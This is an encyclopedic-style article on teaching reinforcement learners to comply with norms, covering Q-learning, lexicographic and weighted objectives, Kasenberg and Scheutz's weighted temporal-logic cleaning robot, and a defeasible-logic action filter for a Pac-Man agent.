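# Weighted norm-violation counts as a prioritized objective for reinforcement learners

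## Reinforcement learning, norms and putting compliance before reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Designers usually choose the reward to match one job, such as winning a game or reaching an address. Most jobs outside games also come with rules. A delivery car, for example, has to keep to the speed limit and stop at red lights. Since the mid-2010s, several research groups have tried to teach agents such rules by penalizing each breach, and some put avoiding penalties ahead of earning the reward for the job. Their work draws on the mathematics of decisions with several objectives and on the logic of obligation.

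### How an agent learns from reward

Researchers describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

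Take a robot on a grid of six cells:

```
D  E  F
A  B  C
```

The robot starts in A and can move up, down, left or right. A parcel lies in C. The move into C earns a reward of 10 and ends the run, and every other move earns 0. Every move works here, though in a more realistic version the wheels might slip one time in ten.

The agent gives later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by the discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the route through B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the start, because the reward comes on the second move. The route through D, E and F takes four moves and is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

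The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. In A, "right" has a Q-value of 9 and "up" has 7.29. An agent that knew all its Q-values would only have to take the action with the highest one. Q-learning is a method for estimating them from experience, without any map of the surroundings. After each move from s to a new state s′, the agent applies this rule:

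Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the old estimate. Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and the robot goes right twice. Its move from A to B changes nothing, since every action in B still has the value 0. Its move from B to C raises Q(B, right) to 5. If it takes the same route again, Q(A, right) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, and on a third run to 4.5. Q(B, right) gradually approaches 10 and Q(A, right) approaches 9, provided the robot also keeps trying the other actions now and then.

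### What a set of norms contains

A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission that applies to the agent, often only under certain conditions. "At a red light, stop" is a conditional obligation, which logicians write O(stop | red). A prohibition is an obligation to refrain from something.

Permissions act as exceptions. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a traffic code that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. A human driver understands this immediately, but a machine needs two more rules. The first is that turning right counts as proceeding, since otherwise the permission would not be an exception to the prohibition. The second defines "safe", for instance by counting any movement within a metre of another object as unsafe. Rules by which one thing counts as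 another are called constitutive norms. A normative system consists of a set of norms, these definitions and a way of settling conflicts.

A violation occurs when the agent fails to do something obligatory or does something forbidden. Detecting one can take a chain of inference. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, imagines a rule against violating patients' privacy and a log entry showing that someone opened file X. Opening the file is a violation only because of a constitutive norm under which it counts as violating privacy. Neufeld makes such inferences using defeasible deontic logic, in which a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one.

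Norms can also conflict, so that no action satisfies all of them. For example, a driver must not exceed the speed limit, but a driver with a dying child in the car ought to speed to the hospital. A normative system can settle such conflicts by ranking its norms or by giving each a numerical weight. A plain violation count treats all violations alike, while the violation cost multiplies each violation by its weight before adding them up. If running a red light has a weight of 10 and failing to signal a weight of 1, eleven turns without a signal have a higher violation cost than one red light. If the red-light norm instead has a higher rank, no number of missed signals is as bad as running the light.

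In a normative deadlock, every available action breaks some norm. Neufeld (2024) describes a self-driving car at the end of a one-way street that leads only onto a private road, so the car can either trespass or reverse illegally.

Legal codes also contain rules for people who have already broken a rule. Drivers must not hit parked cars, and a driver who has hit one must stop and leave a name. The duty to stop and leave a name is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when someone has violated another obligation. A scheme that records only whether a trip was free of violations cannot distinguish a driver who stops after hitting a car from one who flees.

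### Norms that stretch over time

Many norms concern the order of events rather than a single act. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Its formulas describe a run, the sequence of states the agent passes through, and are built from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the light is red". Three of its operators matter most here.

- "Always p" holds if p is true now and at every later step. Example: always, if the light is red, the car is not proceeding.
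- "Eventually p" holds if p is true now or at some later step. Example: eventually the car is parked.
- "p until q" holds if q becomes true at some step and p is true at every step before it. Example: after a breakdown, the hazard lights are on until the tow truck arrives.

An automaton, a small machine with a few internal states, can keep track of a formula while the agent acts. It moves between its states according to what is true at each step. The red-light formula needs only two states, "intact" and "broken". The automaton stays in "intact" until the car proceeds while the light is red, then moves to "broken" and never leaves. The hazard-light formula needs three states. The automaton stays in "waiting" while the lights are on and no truck has come, moves to "fulfilled" when the truck arrives, and moves to "broken" if the lights go off before then. A run that stays in "waiting" forever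 also fails, since "until" requires the truck to come, but no single step reveals that failure. The same is true of a formula with "eventually", because the required event could still happen at a later step.

In a Markov decision process, the reward can depend only on the present state and action, while a temporal norm may depend on something that happened twenty steps ago. If the designer adds the automaton's state to the description of the agent's state, that description includes the relevant history, so the reward can depend on it.

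Temporal logic suits plain safety constraints better than legal codes. Neufeld (2024) points out that it has no natural way to express constitutive norms or permissions that override prohibitions. A designer can work around these gaps by hand, but risks mistranslating the norms.

### One number or a strict order

Suppose cell B of the grid is a flower bed that the robot must not enter. The trained robot drives straight across it, because the reward of 10 does not depend on avoiding the flowers. Its designer can keep this task reward and add a second reward function that gives −1 for entering B and 0 otherwise. The robot then keeps two tables of Q-values, which give each action a violation value and a task value. In A, the pair for "right" is (−1, 9) and the pair for "up" is (0, 7.29). Neither action is better on both values, so the robot needs a rule for comparing pairs.

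Scalarisation combines the objectives into a weighted sum. If violations have weight w, an action's score is its task value plus w times its violation value, and the robot goes round the flower bed once w exceeds 1.71. In lexicographic choice, the agent finds the best actions on the first objective and uses the second only to choose among them.

Three actions with simpler numbers make the difference plain:

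| Action | Violation value | Task value | Score at w = 2 | Score at w = 5 | Score at w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that considers only task reward picks a. Lexicographic choice first drops a, because b and c have the better violation value, and then picks c because its task value of 5 is higher than b's 2. Scalarisation picks c only when w exceeds 5. When w is exactly 5, a and c tie, and when it is lower, the agent picks a and breaks the norm. If the task value of a rose to 100, scalarisation would pick c only if w exceeded 95, while lexicographic choice would still pick c.

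Weighted sums remain popular because a weighted sum of rewards still adds up step by step, so designers can use standard algorithms unchanged (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024, *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*). But someone must set an exchange rate between things with no common unit, such as money, time and carbon emissions. Weighted sums also miss some sensible compromises, a limitation that Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) call fundamental in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*. Suppose three options have the pairs (0, 0), (−1, 4) and (−2, 10), and w is the weight on the first number. The middle option beats (0, 0) only if w is below 4 and beats (−2, 10) only if w is above 6, so no weight selects it.

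Lexicographic choice is also extreme in how it treats small risks. If action a has a violation value of −0.001, equivalent to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single violation, the agent still rejects it, however much task value it gives up. A scalarising agent would need a weight above 5,000 to do the same, and a smaller risk would require a larger weight. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) notes that some lexicographic preferences have no equivalent in a single score, and this growing weight is one way to see why. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, however, a large enough weight exists whenever full compliance is possible.

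Both rules rely on Q-values, which average over possible outcomes and discount later ones. Because of the averaging, one certain violation and a one-in-ten chance of ten violations both have a value of −1 if they happen immediately. Averages suit a logistics company that makes many deliveries, an example from Vamplew and colleagues, but not a patient who will undergo one treatment and cares about its outcome. Discounting gives later violations less weight. With γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps away counts for about 0.35, so two of them weigh less than one violation now.

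### Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning

The standard way to combine lexicographic choice with Q-learning goes back to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is a hungry donkey halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the other. Unwilling to lose either, it stays where it is and starves. A sensible compromise is to eat enough to stay alive and, subject to that, lose as few plates as possible. Gábor and colleagues therefore cap the value of food at the amount the donkey needs to survive. All policies that keep it alive then tie on food and are ranked by the number of stolen plates.

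Neufeld uses a simplified version from 2011, which works as follows.

1. The designer puts the objectives in order of priority and gives each a threshold. The last objective has an infinite threshold, since more of it is always better.
2. The agent keeps a separate table of Q-values for each objective and updates each table with that objective's own reward.
3. When it has to act, the agent clips every Q-value at the threshold: CQᵢ(s, a) = min(Qᵢ(s, a), Cᵢ).
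4. It starts with all available actions and keeps those with the highest clipped value on the first objective. Among these it keeps the ones with the highest clipped value on the second, and so on down the list.
5. It takes one of the actions that remain.

The threshold is the point beyond which the designer no longer cares about an objective. In an example from Tercan and Prabhu, "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold, whereas "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is a slack, which depends on how well the agent could have done.

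The natural threshold for norms is 0. Penalties are never positive, so no violation value exceeds 0, clipping changes nothing, and the agent follows a strict order. With a threshold of −1, all three actions in the table clip to −1 and tie, so the agent picks action a for its task value. This threshold allows one expected violation. The agent would still reject an action with the pair (−2, 20) before comparing task values.

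The method has weaknesses that ordinary Q-learning does not. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows. Tercan and Prabhu stress that this equation does not hold for thresholded objectives, so neither does the proof that Q-learning finds the best policy. For example, the donkey at the same plate should eat if it is still hungry and guard the food if it has had enough, so the right action depends on what it has already received. A common remedy is to add a record of past rewards to the state.

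Gábor and colleagues clip the values during learning. According to Tercan and Prabhu, Li and Czarnecki found that this biases the estimates and proposed a different update in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

Small estimation errors can do large damage near a threshold. Ding and colleagues study a toy problem in which a trader flies to another planet and back and wants the fastest plan with at least an 88% chance of success. The best plan succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. Another takes only 8.5 units but succeeds 85% of the time. An agent that overestimates the second plan's chance of success by three percentage points will choose it, because it appears to meet the 88% requirement. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an error of that size does little harm, since the wrongly chosen action must be nearly as good as the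 best one.

A strict order has a similar problem, because learned values seldom tie exactly. Suppose the agent estimates the violation values of b and c as −0.01 and −0.02, when both are really 0. It will then pick b and lose three units of task value to noise. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) add a small tolerance so that near-ties count as ties. They also change the update rule so that the maximum for a lower objective is taken only over actions the higher objectives still allow. Without that restriction, an action could have a high task value because of a forbidden action that follows it.

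Skalse and colleagues prove that their method reaches a lexicographically best policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance τ is smaller than the gap between the true values of any two actions. They acknowledge that designers generally cannot know this gap in advance. For any other τ, they show that the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ / (1 − γ). With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1, so if each violation carries a penalty of −1, the loss is at most that of one extra immediate violation.

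### Which acts, and how large a penalty

None of these algorithms supplies the penalties. Neufeld (2024) points out that anyone designing such a scheme has to decide which acts to penalize and how large each penalty should be.

In much of the earlier work, a designer chooses which acts to penalise by listing the events that seem wrong. This is easy for a flower bed but hard for a right turn at a red light, where the answer depends on a prohibition, a permission and two definitions. The size of the penalty matters most under scalarisation, where it determines whether the agent complies at all. Neufeld proves that the size makes no difference under lexicographic choice with a single penalty for every breach, but it matters again when every option breaks some norm and the agent has to decide which breach is worse.

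## A cleaning robot with weighted temporal-logic norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, deal with agents that cannot obey all their norms and must decide which violations are least bad. Their system plans rather than learns. It uses a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome of every action, to calculate a policy before the agent acts. But it still works on a Markov decision process and prioritizes avoiding violations over reward, so its designers face the same questions about penalties as the designers of a learning agent.

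The test case is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that looks after two rooms. A person moves between the rooms with probability 0.125 at each step, and in most runs makes a new mess with probability 0.2 at each step. Vacuuming removes one unit of dirt and uses two units of battery per step. The robot can recharge at a docking station but cannot repair damage to itself. It has up to four norms, each consisting of a weight and a linear temporal logic formula.

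| Norm | Formula in words | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Always, all rooms are clean | 1 |
| Courtesy | Always, the robot does not talk to a person until that person has stopped talking | 5 |
| Self-protection | Always, the robot is free of damage | 200 |
| Human safety | Always, every human is free of injury | 40,000 |

Kasenberg and Scheutz make cleaning the norm with the lowest weight, although it would normally be a task with a reward. The robot in their tests therefore has no task reward, and the weights determine how it prioritizes cleaning against its other duties.

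### When full compliance has no chance

Kasenberg and Scheutz start from an older planning method that joins all the formulas with "and" and selects the policy most likely to make the whole statement true. This works well as long as some policy has a chance of success. The cleaning robot has no such policy, even if cleaning is its only norm, because the person will sooner or later make a mess, and that makes "always, all rooms are clean" false for the run. Every policy has probability zero of satisfying the formula, so the method ranks a robot that vacuums all day the same as one that lets its battery run flat in the first hour.

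In *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg (2018) uses this failure to define a norm conflict as any situation in which the probability of obeying all the norms together is zero. This definition is broader than the usual one because it also covers a single norm that the agent cannot meet.

The older method also chooses badly when full compliance is possible but very unlikely. Suppose one policy complies fully in one run out of a thousand and breaks dozens of norms in the other 999, while another always commits one trivial breach. The older method picks the first policy because its probability of full compliance is 0.001 and the second policy's is zero.

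In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, two obligations that cannot both be met imply that everything is obligatory, a result known as normative explosion. Philosophers have ways to block this result, but these weaken principles that otherwise seem self-evident, such as "ought implies can". Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid the problem by calculating how well the agent could satisfy its norms in its actual environment, instead of drawing logical conclusions from the conflicting norms. They treat the norms the agent would obey in that best case as the binding ones.

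### Skipping moments at a price

To evaluate an agent that breaks a norm, a planner needs a measure of how badly the agent breaks it. Researchers working on self-driving cars had already developed such a measure. A car that must reach an address and "always stay in the right lane" cannot do both if a parked car blocks the lane, but a human driver would go around it.

Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, measure how badly a drive violates a rule by deleting moments from its record until the rest satisfies the rule. Each deleted moment adds a penalty equal to its duration multiplied by the rule's weight, and the lowest total penalty that suffices is the route's "level of unsafety" for that rule. If overtaking the parked car takes four seconds in the wrong lane, those four seconds must be deleted, and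 the penalty is four times the weight of the lane rule. To avoid trying every possible set of deletions, the planner adds transitions to the rule's automaton that let it continue after a violation, each with its own penalty. The planner can then find the least unsafe route by searching for the path with the lowest total penalty.

Their car has rules in three ranked classes. Staying off the pavement comes first, and not crossing a solid centre line comes second. The third class contains two rules that trade off by weight, one against driving in the wrong direction (weight 1) and one against crossing a dotted line (weight 10). In one simulation, two obstacles stood in the right lane. Without the dotted-line rule, the car pulled back into its lane between them. With the rule, that route had an unsafety of 87.4, so the planner kept the car in the wrong lane until it had passed both obstacles,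 which had a lower unsafety of 84.1. The researchers also ran the planner on a golf cart on a university campus in Singapore, where it drove at about 10 km/h and moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled vehicle.

This car's planner considers only routes that reach the destination, so it would never keep the car parked to avoid breaking a rule. Among those routes it picks the least unsafe, using travel time only to break ties. In one run, the first minute of computing produced a route with an unsafety of 28.3. A second minute produced a much longer route with an unsafety of 1.6, which the planner chose.

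The work extends a planner that Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013) developed for simpler, discrete models in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*. In a companion paper, *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) measure violations more coarsely. They give each formula a reward that the robot earns only if the whole run satisfies the formula, and look for the run with the highest total. Breaking a rule once loses its whole reward, so this measure, unlike erasing moments, doesn't distinguish a car that swerves round one obstacle from one that spends the whole day on the wrong side of the road.

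The name "weighted skipping" comes from Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues (2015), in *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*. In their example, a user tells a robot not to go on the carpets until it has reached the slippers, but carpets lie between the robot and the slippers. The user assigns a cost of 1 to the carpet and 10 to the slippers. Crossing one carpet costs 1 and staying put costs 10, so the robot crosses. The user assigns costs to individual statements within a formula, rather than to the whole formula, and can therefore indicate which part of an instruction matters more. If one step goes wrong in several respects, the user can have the planner add up the costs or count only the largest. Lahijanian and colleagues recommend the sum for independent tasks and the maximum for interdependent ones.

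By 2023 the standard name for this kind of planning was minimum-violation synthesis, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines as minimising the penalties for broken rules when no plan can satisfy them all. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) still cites the paper by Reyes Castro and colleagues.

### Keeping and suspending norms

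Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that the weighted-skipping planners assume that every action has a single known result and that the run ends. Neither assumption holds for the cleaning robot, which shares its rooms with an unpredictable person and works indefinitely.

In their version, the robot picks a physical action at every step and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the norm's automaton reads what is true at that step and moves as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is, as though the step had not happened, and the robot receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

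The cleaning norm's automaton, like the one for red lights, has only the states "intact" and "broken". Once a dirty floor has sent it to "broken", it stays there whatever the robot does. Suspending the norm while the floor is dirty keeps the automaton in "intact". The robot incurs a penalty of 1 for each dirty step, so it still has a reason to clean the floor and end the penalties.

The violation cost of a run adds up these payments, with later ones discounted:

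violation cost = W₀ + γ · W₁ + γ² · W₂ + …

Here Wₜ is the total weight of the norms that the robot suspends at step t, and γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, a policy that suspends a norm forever would have an infinite total weight, and the planner could not compare two such policies.

To find the policy with the lowest expected cost, the planner builds a larger decision process. Each state combines a state of the environment with the state of every norm's automaton, and each action combines a physical action with a choice to keep or suspend each norm. The planner solves this process by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates each state's estimated cost from those of the states that can follow it, until the estimates converge.

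Minimising the weighted violation count alone would leave a loophole, because keeping a norm adds nothing to the count, even at a step that sends its automaton to "broken". A robot could keep every norm at every step, let all the automata break, and still have a count of zero. If a norm contains "eventually", the robot could also put off the required event for ever without suspending the norm.

Kasenberg and Scheutz close the loophole with accepting end components. An end component is a set of states in which the robot can remain forever if it sticks to certain actions, and those actions also let it get from any state in the set to any other. The component is accepting if a robot that keeps moving through all of its states satisfies every formula, apart from the steps it skips at a penalty. A component does not qualify if the cleaning automaton is in "broken" or if another automaton is stuck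 waiting for an event that never happens. The planner requires the robot to end up in an accepting component. If the robot cannot reach one from a given state, the planner assigns that state the highest possible penalty, which is about four million with the weights in the table and γ = 0.99, and never lowers it.

Inside an accepting component, the behaviour with the lowest weighted violation count may leave out a state that some norm requires the robot to revisit repeatedly. One remedy is to make the robot occasionally take a random action, so that it eventually visits every state. In practice, Kasenberg and Scheutz had more success keeping only the actions that minimize the count and looking for accepting components among those. This solved the problem in every environment they tried, though they do not prove that it always will.

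### Revising the record

The robot has to choose between keeping and suspending a norm before it knows how a step will turn out. Suppose it keeps the cleaning norm, and the person drops crumbs in that same step. The automaton for cleaning is now in the "broken" state, and the robot records the norm as permanently broken.

To prevent this, the robot reviews its records after each step. It considers every sequence of keeps and suspensions that fits what has happened, and discards those from which it can no longer reach an accepting component. From the rest, it adopts the sequence with the lowest total of past and expected future penalties. In this example, it would mark the step with the crumbs as suspended, add the weight of 1 to its penalty total, and carry on cleaning, still bound by the norm.

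The revision leaves the robot's actions unchanged and finds the lowest-cost description of the past under which the norm still applies. This is similar to erasing moments from a drive. Kasenberg defines the violation cost of a run for one norm as the discounted size of the smallest set of steps whose removal lets the remaining steps satisfy the norm. The cost for the whole set of norms is the weighted sum of these costs.

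For each state, the planner lists the permitted actions, which all have the same minimal expected violation cost. Another method can then choose among them, for instance by task reward. This is lexicographic choice with violation cost as the first objective. How much freedom the second method has depends on how often actions tie. The cleaning norm probably breaks most ties, because almost anything the robot does affects how soon the floor is clean. None of the experiments includes a task reward, so they do not show how much freedom remains.

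### Puddles, broken glass and a phone call

Kasenberg and Scheutz ran the robot through four scenarios, all with γ = 0.99. In the first, cleaning is its only norm. The robot moves between the rooms and vacuums for as long as its battery allows, then docks and recharges. It recharges even though a floor may be dirty during each step at the dock, because the floors would stay dirty forever if the battery ran out.

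The second scenario adds the self-protection norm and a puddle in one of the rooms. Vacuuming the puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle evaporates in three steps if the robot leaves it alone. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while the penalty for a single step of damage is 200. The robot waits, and if the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, it goes and cleans that up.

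In the third scenario, the robot finds broken glass, which does not disappear by itself. Vacuuming the glass damages the robot, but leaving it there injures the person each time they enter the room. At this stage the robot has no way to warn anyone. Leaving the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least 5,001: 1 for the dirty floor and 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,000 for the risk of injury. Vacuuming it carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums up the glass despite the damage.

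In the last scenario the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone in the other room and does not change rooms while talking. Someone who knows about the glass can walk in safely. All four norms apply, and for simplicity the person makes no new messes. The robot needs one step to reach the other room, and the call is still going on by then with probability 0.8, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After that the robot can leave the glass on the floor forever, for a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call, warns the person and never cleans up the glass.

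Kasenberg reports that the results in all the simulated environments matched the researchers' intuition about the right behaviour. This is modest evidence, because the researchers chose both the weights and the scenarios, did not compare their planner with any other, and did not ask other people whether they agreed with the robot's behaviour. The scenarios do show that the method carries out the trade-offs its weights imply, including trade-offs that involve chance events or norms the robot can never fully satisfy.

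### What the discount factor decides

The outcome of the phone call depends heavily on the discount factor. Kasenberg and Scheutz calculate it only for γ = 0.99. The other figures in the next table, and the rest of the arithmetic through the paragraph on distant injuries, come from applying their formula to other cases and are not in their paper.

| γ | Glass on the floor for ever | Warning, then leaving the glass | Vacuuming at once | Cheaper choice |
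|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 53.92 | 200 | Leave it |
| 0.99 | 100 | 103.96 | 200 | Leave it |
| 0.995 | 200 | 203.98 | 200 | Vacuum |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,004.00 | 200 | Vacuum |

With the same norms, weights and room, the preferred behavior changes at a discount factor of about 0.9949, where the total penalty for neglecting the cleaning norm forever is about equal to the penalty for one step of damage.

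The effect of delaying the job by one step also explains this. At γ = 0.99, the delay reduces the discounted damage penalty by 1%, or 2, and adds a penalty of 1 for another dirty step, so the robot does better by waiting. The same is true at every later step, so it waits forever. At γ = 0.995, the delay reduces the damage penalty by only 1, which equals the penalty for the extra dirty step, so waiting no longer has an advantage.

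A discount factor of 0.99 also limits the total penalty for breaking any norm forever to 100 times its weight. Never cleaning therefore cannot outweigh one certain, immediate step of damage, so the weights act almost like a ranking of these two norms. This no longer holds at γ = 0.999, because the penalty is about 182 for 201 consecutive dirty steps and about 221 for 250.

Discounting also affects the most serious norm. At γ = 0.99, an injury to a person 528 steps from now counts for less than 200, so with these weights the robot would allow that injury rather than incur one step of damage now.

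Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting future wrongs debatable and mention two alternatives. One is to plan only for a fixed number of steps, which they consider just as short-sighted. The other is to minimise the average cost per step over an endless run. A finite number of violations then makes no difference, however serious they are, because their cost averages out to zero. They suggest that a mixture might work better and leave it to future research. A designer who uses their method has to choose the discount factor γ as carefully as the weights, even though it looks like a technical setting.

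### The price of adding norms

The number of norms is the main practical obstacle. If each norm's automaton has only two states, a planner with n norms must handle up to 2ⁿ versions of every environment state. It must also handle 2ⁿ versions of every physical action, because the robot can keep or suspend each norm separately. Four norms give 16 of each. Twenty norms, far fewer than a traffic code contains, give more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that their method's time and memory needs grow exponentially and soon make it unusable, even for a moderate number of norms. They propose looking for shortcuts that pick out the norms likely to matter in a given situation.

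They also acknowledge that an agent rarely has a complete model of its environment. Uncertainty about the model could change the robot's decisions. In the glass scenario, for example, the figure of 5,001 depends on knowing that the person changes rooms one time in eight.

Linear temporal logic has the gaps that Neufeld describes, and Kasenberg notes that it also has no symbols for obligation. The planner can therefore count breaches of a formula such as "always, all rooms are clean", but it cannot infer one duty from another. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) had already criticised researchers for using temporal logic to check compliance without first asking whether it can represent obligations and prohibitions soundly. It argues from a paradox modelled on real-life norms.

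Explicit formulas make it easier for the robot to explain its actions, and the Tufts group worked on this next. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, built a system that answers "why" questions in English. It compares what the agent did with what it could have done, and reports which rules the alternative would have broken. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019) extends the system so that a user can give a shopping robot a new norm with a sentence that starts "you must". The user can also ask the robot to suppose that a norm did not exist, hear what it would have done, and then make the change permanent.

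These additions did not make planning faster. In a 2020 poster on explaining the decisions of such planners, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz described the planner as "Impractical for nontrivial domains". The accompanying paper, *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, covers only deterministic environments. The 2018 method had extended the earlier planners to handle chance, but the poster lists chance among the problems for future work.

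### Inferring the weights from behaviour

The 2018 planner must be given its formulas and weights in advance. The formulas are fairly easy to write down, but few people could say whether an injury is 200 or 2,000 times as bad as damage to a robot. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore developed a second method, inverse norm conflict resolution, which infers the weights from behaviour. Kasenberg summarises it as follows.

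1. The method starts with a list of norms and some records of how an agent behaved.
2. It translates the records into a policy on the combined states of the environment and the norms' automata.
3. For a given set of weights, it uses the planner to calculate the policy with the lowest violation cost.
4. It measures how far the two policies differ by their relative entropy, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another.
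5. It adjusts the weights step by step to make this difference smaller.

The weights it ends up with are those under which an agent that minimises violations would behave most like the one in the records.

A related method of theirs from 2017 looks for the norms themselves by searching for short formulas that the observed agent violates less than an agent acting at random would. The comparison with random behaviour removes statements that are true whatever anyone does. For example, "the walls always stay where they are" fits every record perfectly, but it scores nothing because it fits random behaviour equally well. The search returns a set of candidates that trade off brevity against fit in different ways, and the user should pick only one. As of 2018, Kasenberg had not yet combined the two methods so that an agent could learn several norms together with their weights.

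An observer can learn only a limited amount about the weights from the robot's behaviour. Multiplying all of them by the same number changes no decision, so at best the observer can learn their ratios, and a single choice gives only a bound on a ratio. If an observer of the phone-call scenario knows that cleaning has a weight of 1 and courtesy a weight of 5, they can infer from the robot's decision to leave the glass that self-protection has a weight above 103.96, but it could be 104 or a million. The bound also depends on the discount factor. An observer who believed that the robot used γ = 0.995 would infer a weight above 203.98 from the same behaviour. More scenarios would tighten the bounds if they included close decisions.

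Later research has tried to account for this kind of uncertainty while the agent acts. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents that live among others assign a probability to each set of norms that might be in force and plan with a penalty for violations. An agent can decide which norms to follow by applying a threshold to these probabilities, which suits cases where violations are heavily penalized. Or it can draw a set of norms at random according to the probabilities, follow that set for a fixed number of steps, and then draw again. Random draws lead it to try more kinds of behaviour while it is still unsure which norms hold.

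## A Pac-Man agent whose forbidden actions are filtered out

Researchers at TU Wien and at Data61, part of the Australian science agency CSIRO, used a much lighter method than Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner. They added a module, the normative supervisor, to an agent that had already learned its task. Before the agent chooses each action, the supervisor checks the available actions against a set of norms and removes the forbidden ones. The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

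*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) introduced this action filter with an agent that plays the arcade game Pac-Man. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) reports longer tests with more norms.

### Rules that new information can overturn

The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. A theory in this logic consists of facts about the current situation and three kinds of rules that apply to them.

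- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something speaks against it.
- A defeater (⇝) establishes nothing by itself. It only prevents a defeasible rule from reaching the opposite conclusion.

The theory also has a superiority relation, a list of pairs of rules that states which one wins if they conflict.

To prove an obligation defeasibly, the prover must find a strict or defeasible rule that concludes the obligation and whose conditions all hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must also fail, either because one of its conditions does not hold or because a stronger rule for the obligation overrides it. Two contradictory rules of equal strength therefore block each other, and neither obligation follows.

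The traffic code that forbids proceeding at a red light but permits a safe right turn needs five rules. The rules are adapted from an example in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld's (2023) doctoral thesis on the supervisor and its successors.

```
r1:  clear           →  safe
r2:  red             ⇒  O(not proceed)
r3:  O(not proceed)  ⇒  O(not straight)
r4:  O(not proceed)  ⇒  O(not right)
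r5:  safe            ⇝  O(right)
```

Here "clear" means that nothing is within a metre of the car, and O means "it is obligatory that". Rules r3 and r4 express the definitions that going straight on and turning right both count as proceeding. They take this form because the filter removes an action only if the prover can show that that specific action is forbidden, so a ban on proceeding has to become a ban on each manoeuvre that counts as proceeding.

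Suppose the facts are "red" and "clear".

1. From "clear", r1 yields "safe".
2. From "red", r2 yields O(not proceed). No rule supports the opposite, so the proof succeeds.
3. From O(not proceed), r3 yields O(not straight), again unopposed.
4. From O(not proceed), r4 supports O(not right). But r5 opposes it, because the turn is safe, and no rule beats r5. The proof of O(not right) fails.

The filter removes "straight" and leaves "right" and "wait". Since r5 is a defeater, it creates no duty to turn right. If a cyclist pulls up beside the car, "clear" is no longer a fact, so r5 no longer applies and r4 forbids the turn. Handling a sign that bans right turns on red would require one more rule, r6: sign ⇒ O(not right), and an entry in the superiority relation that puts r6 above r5.

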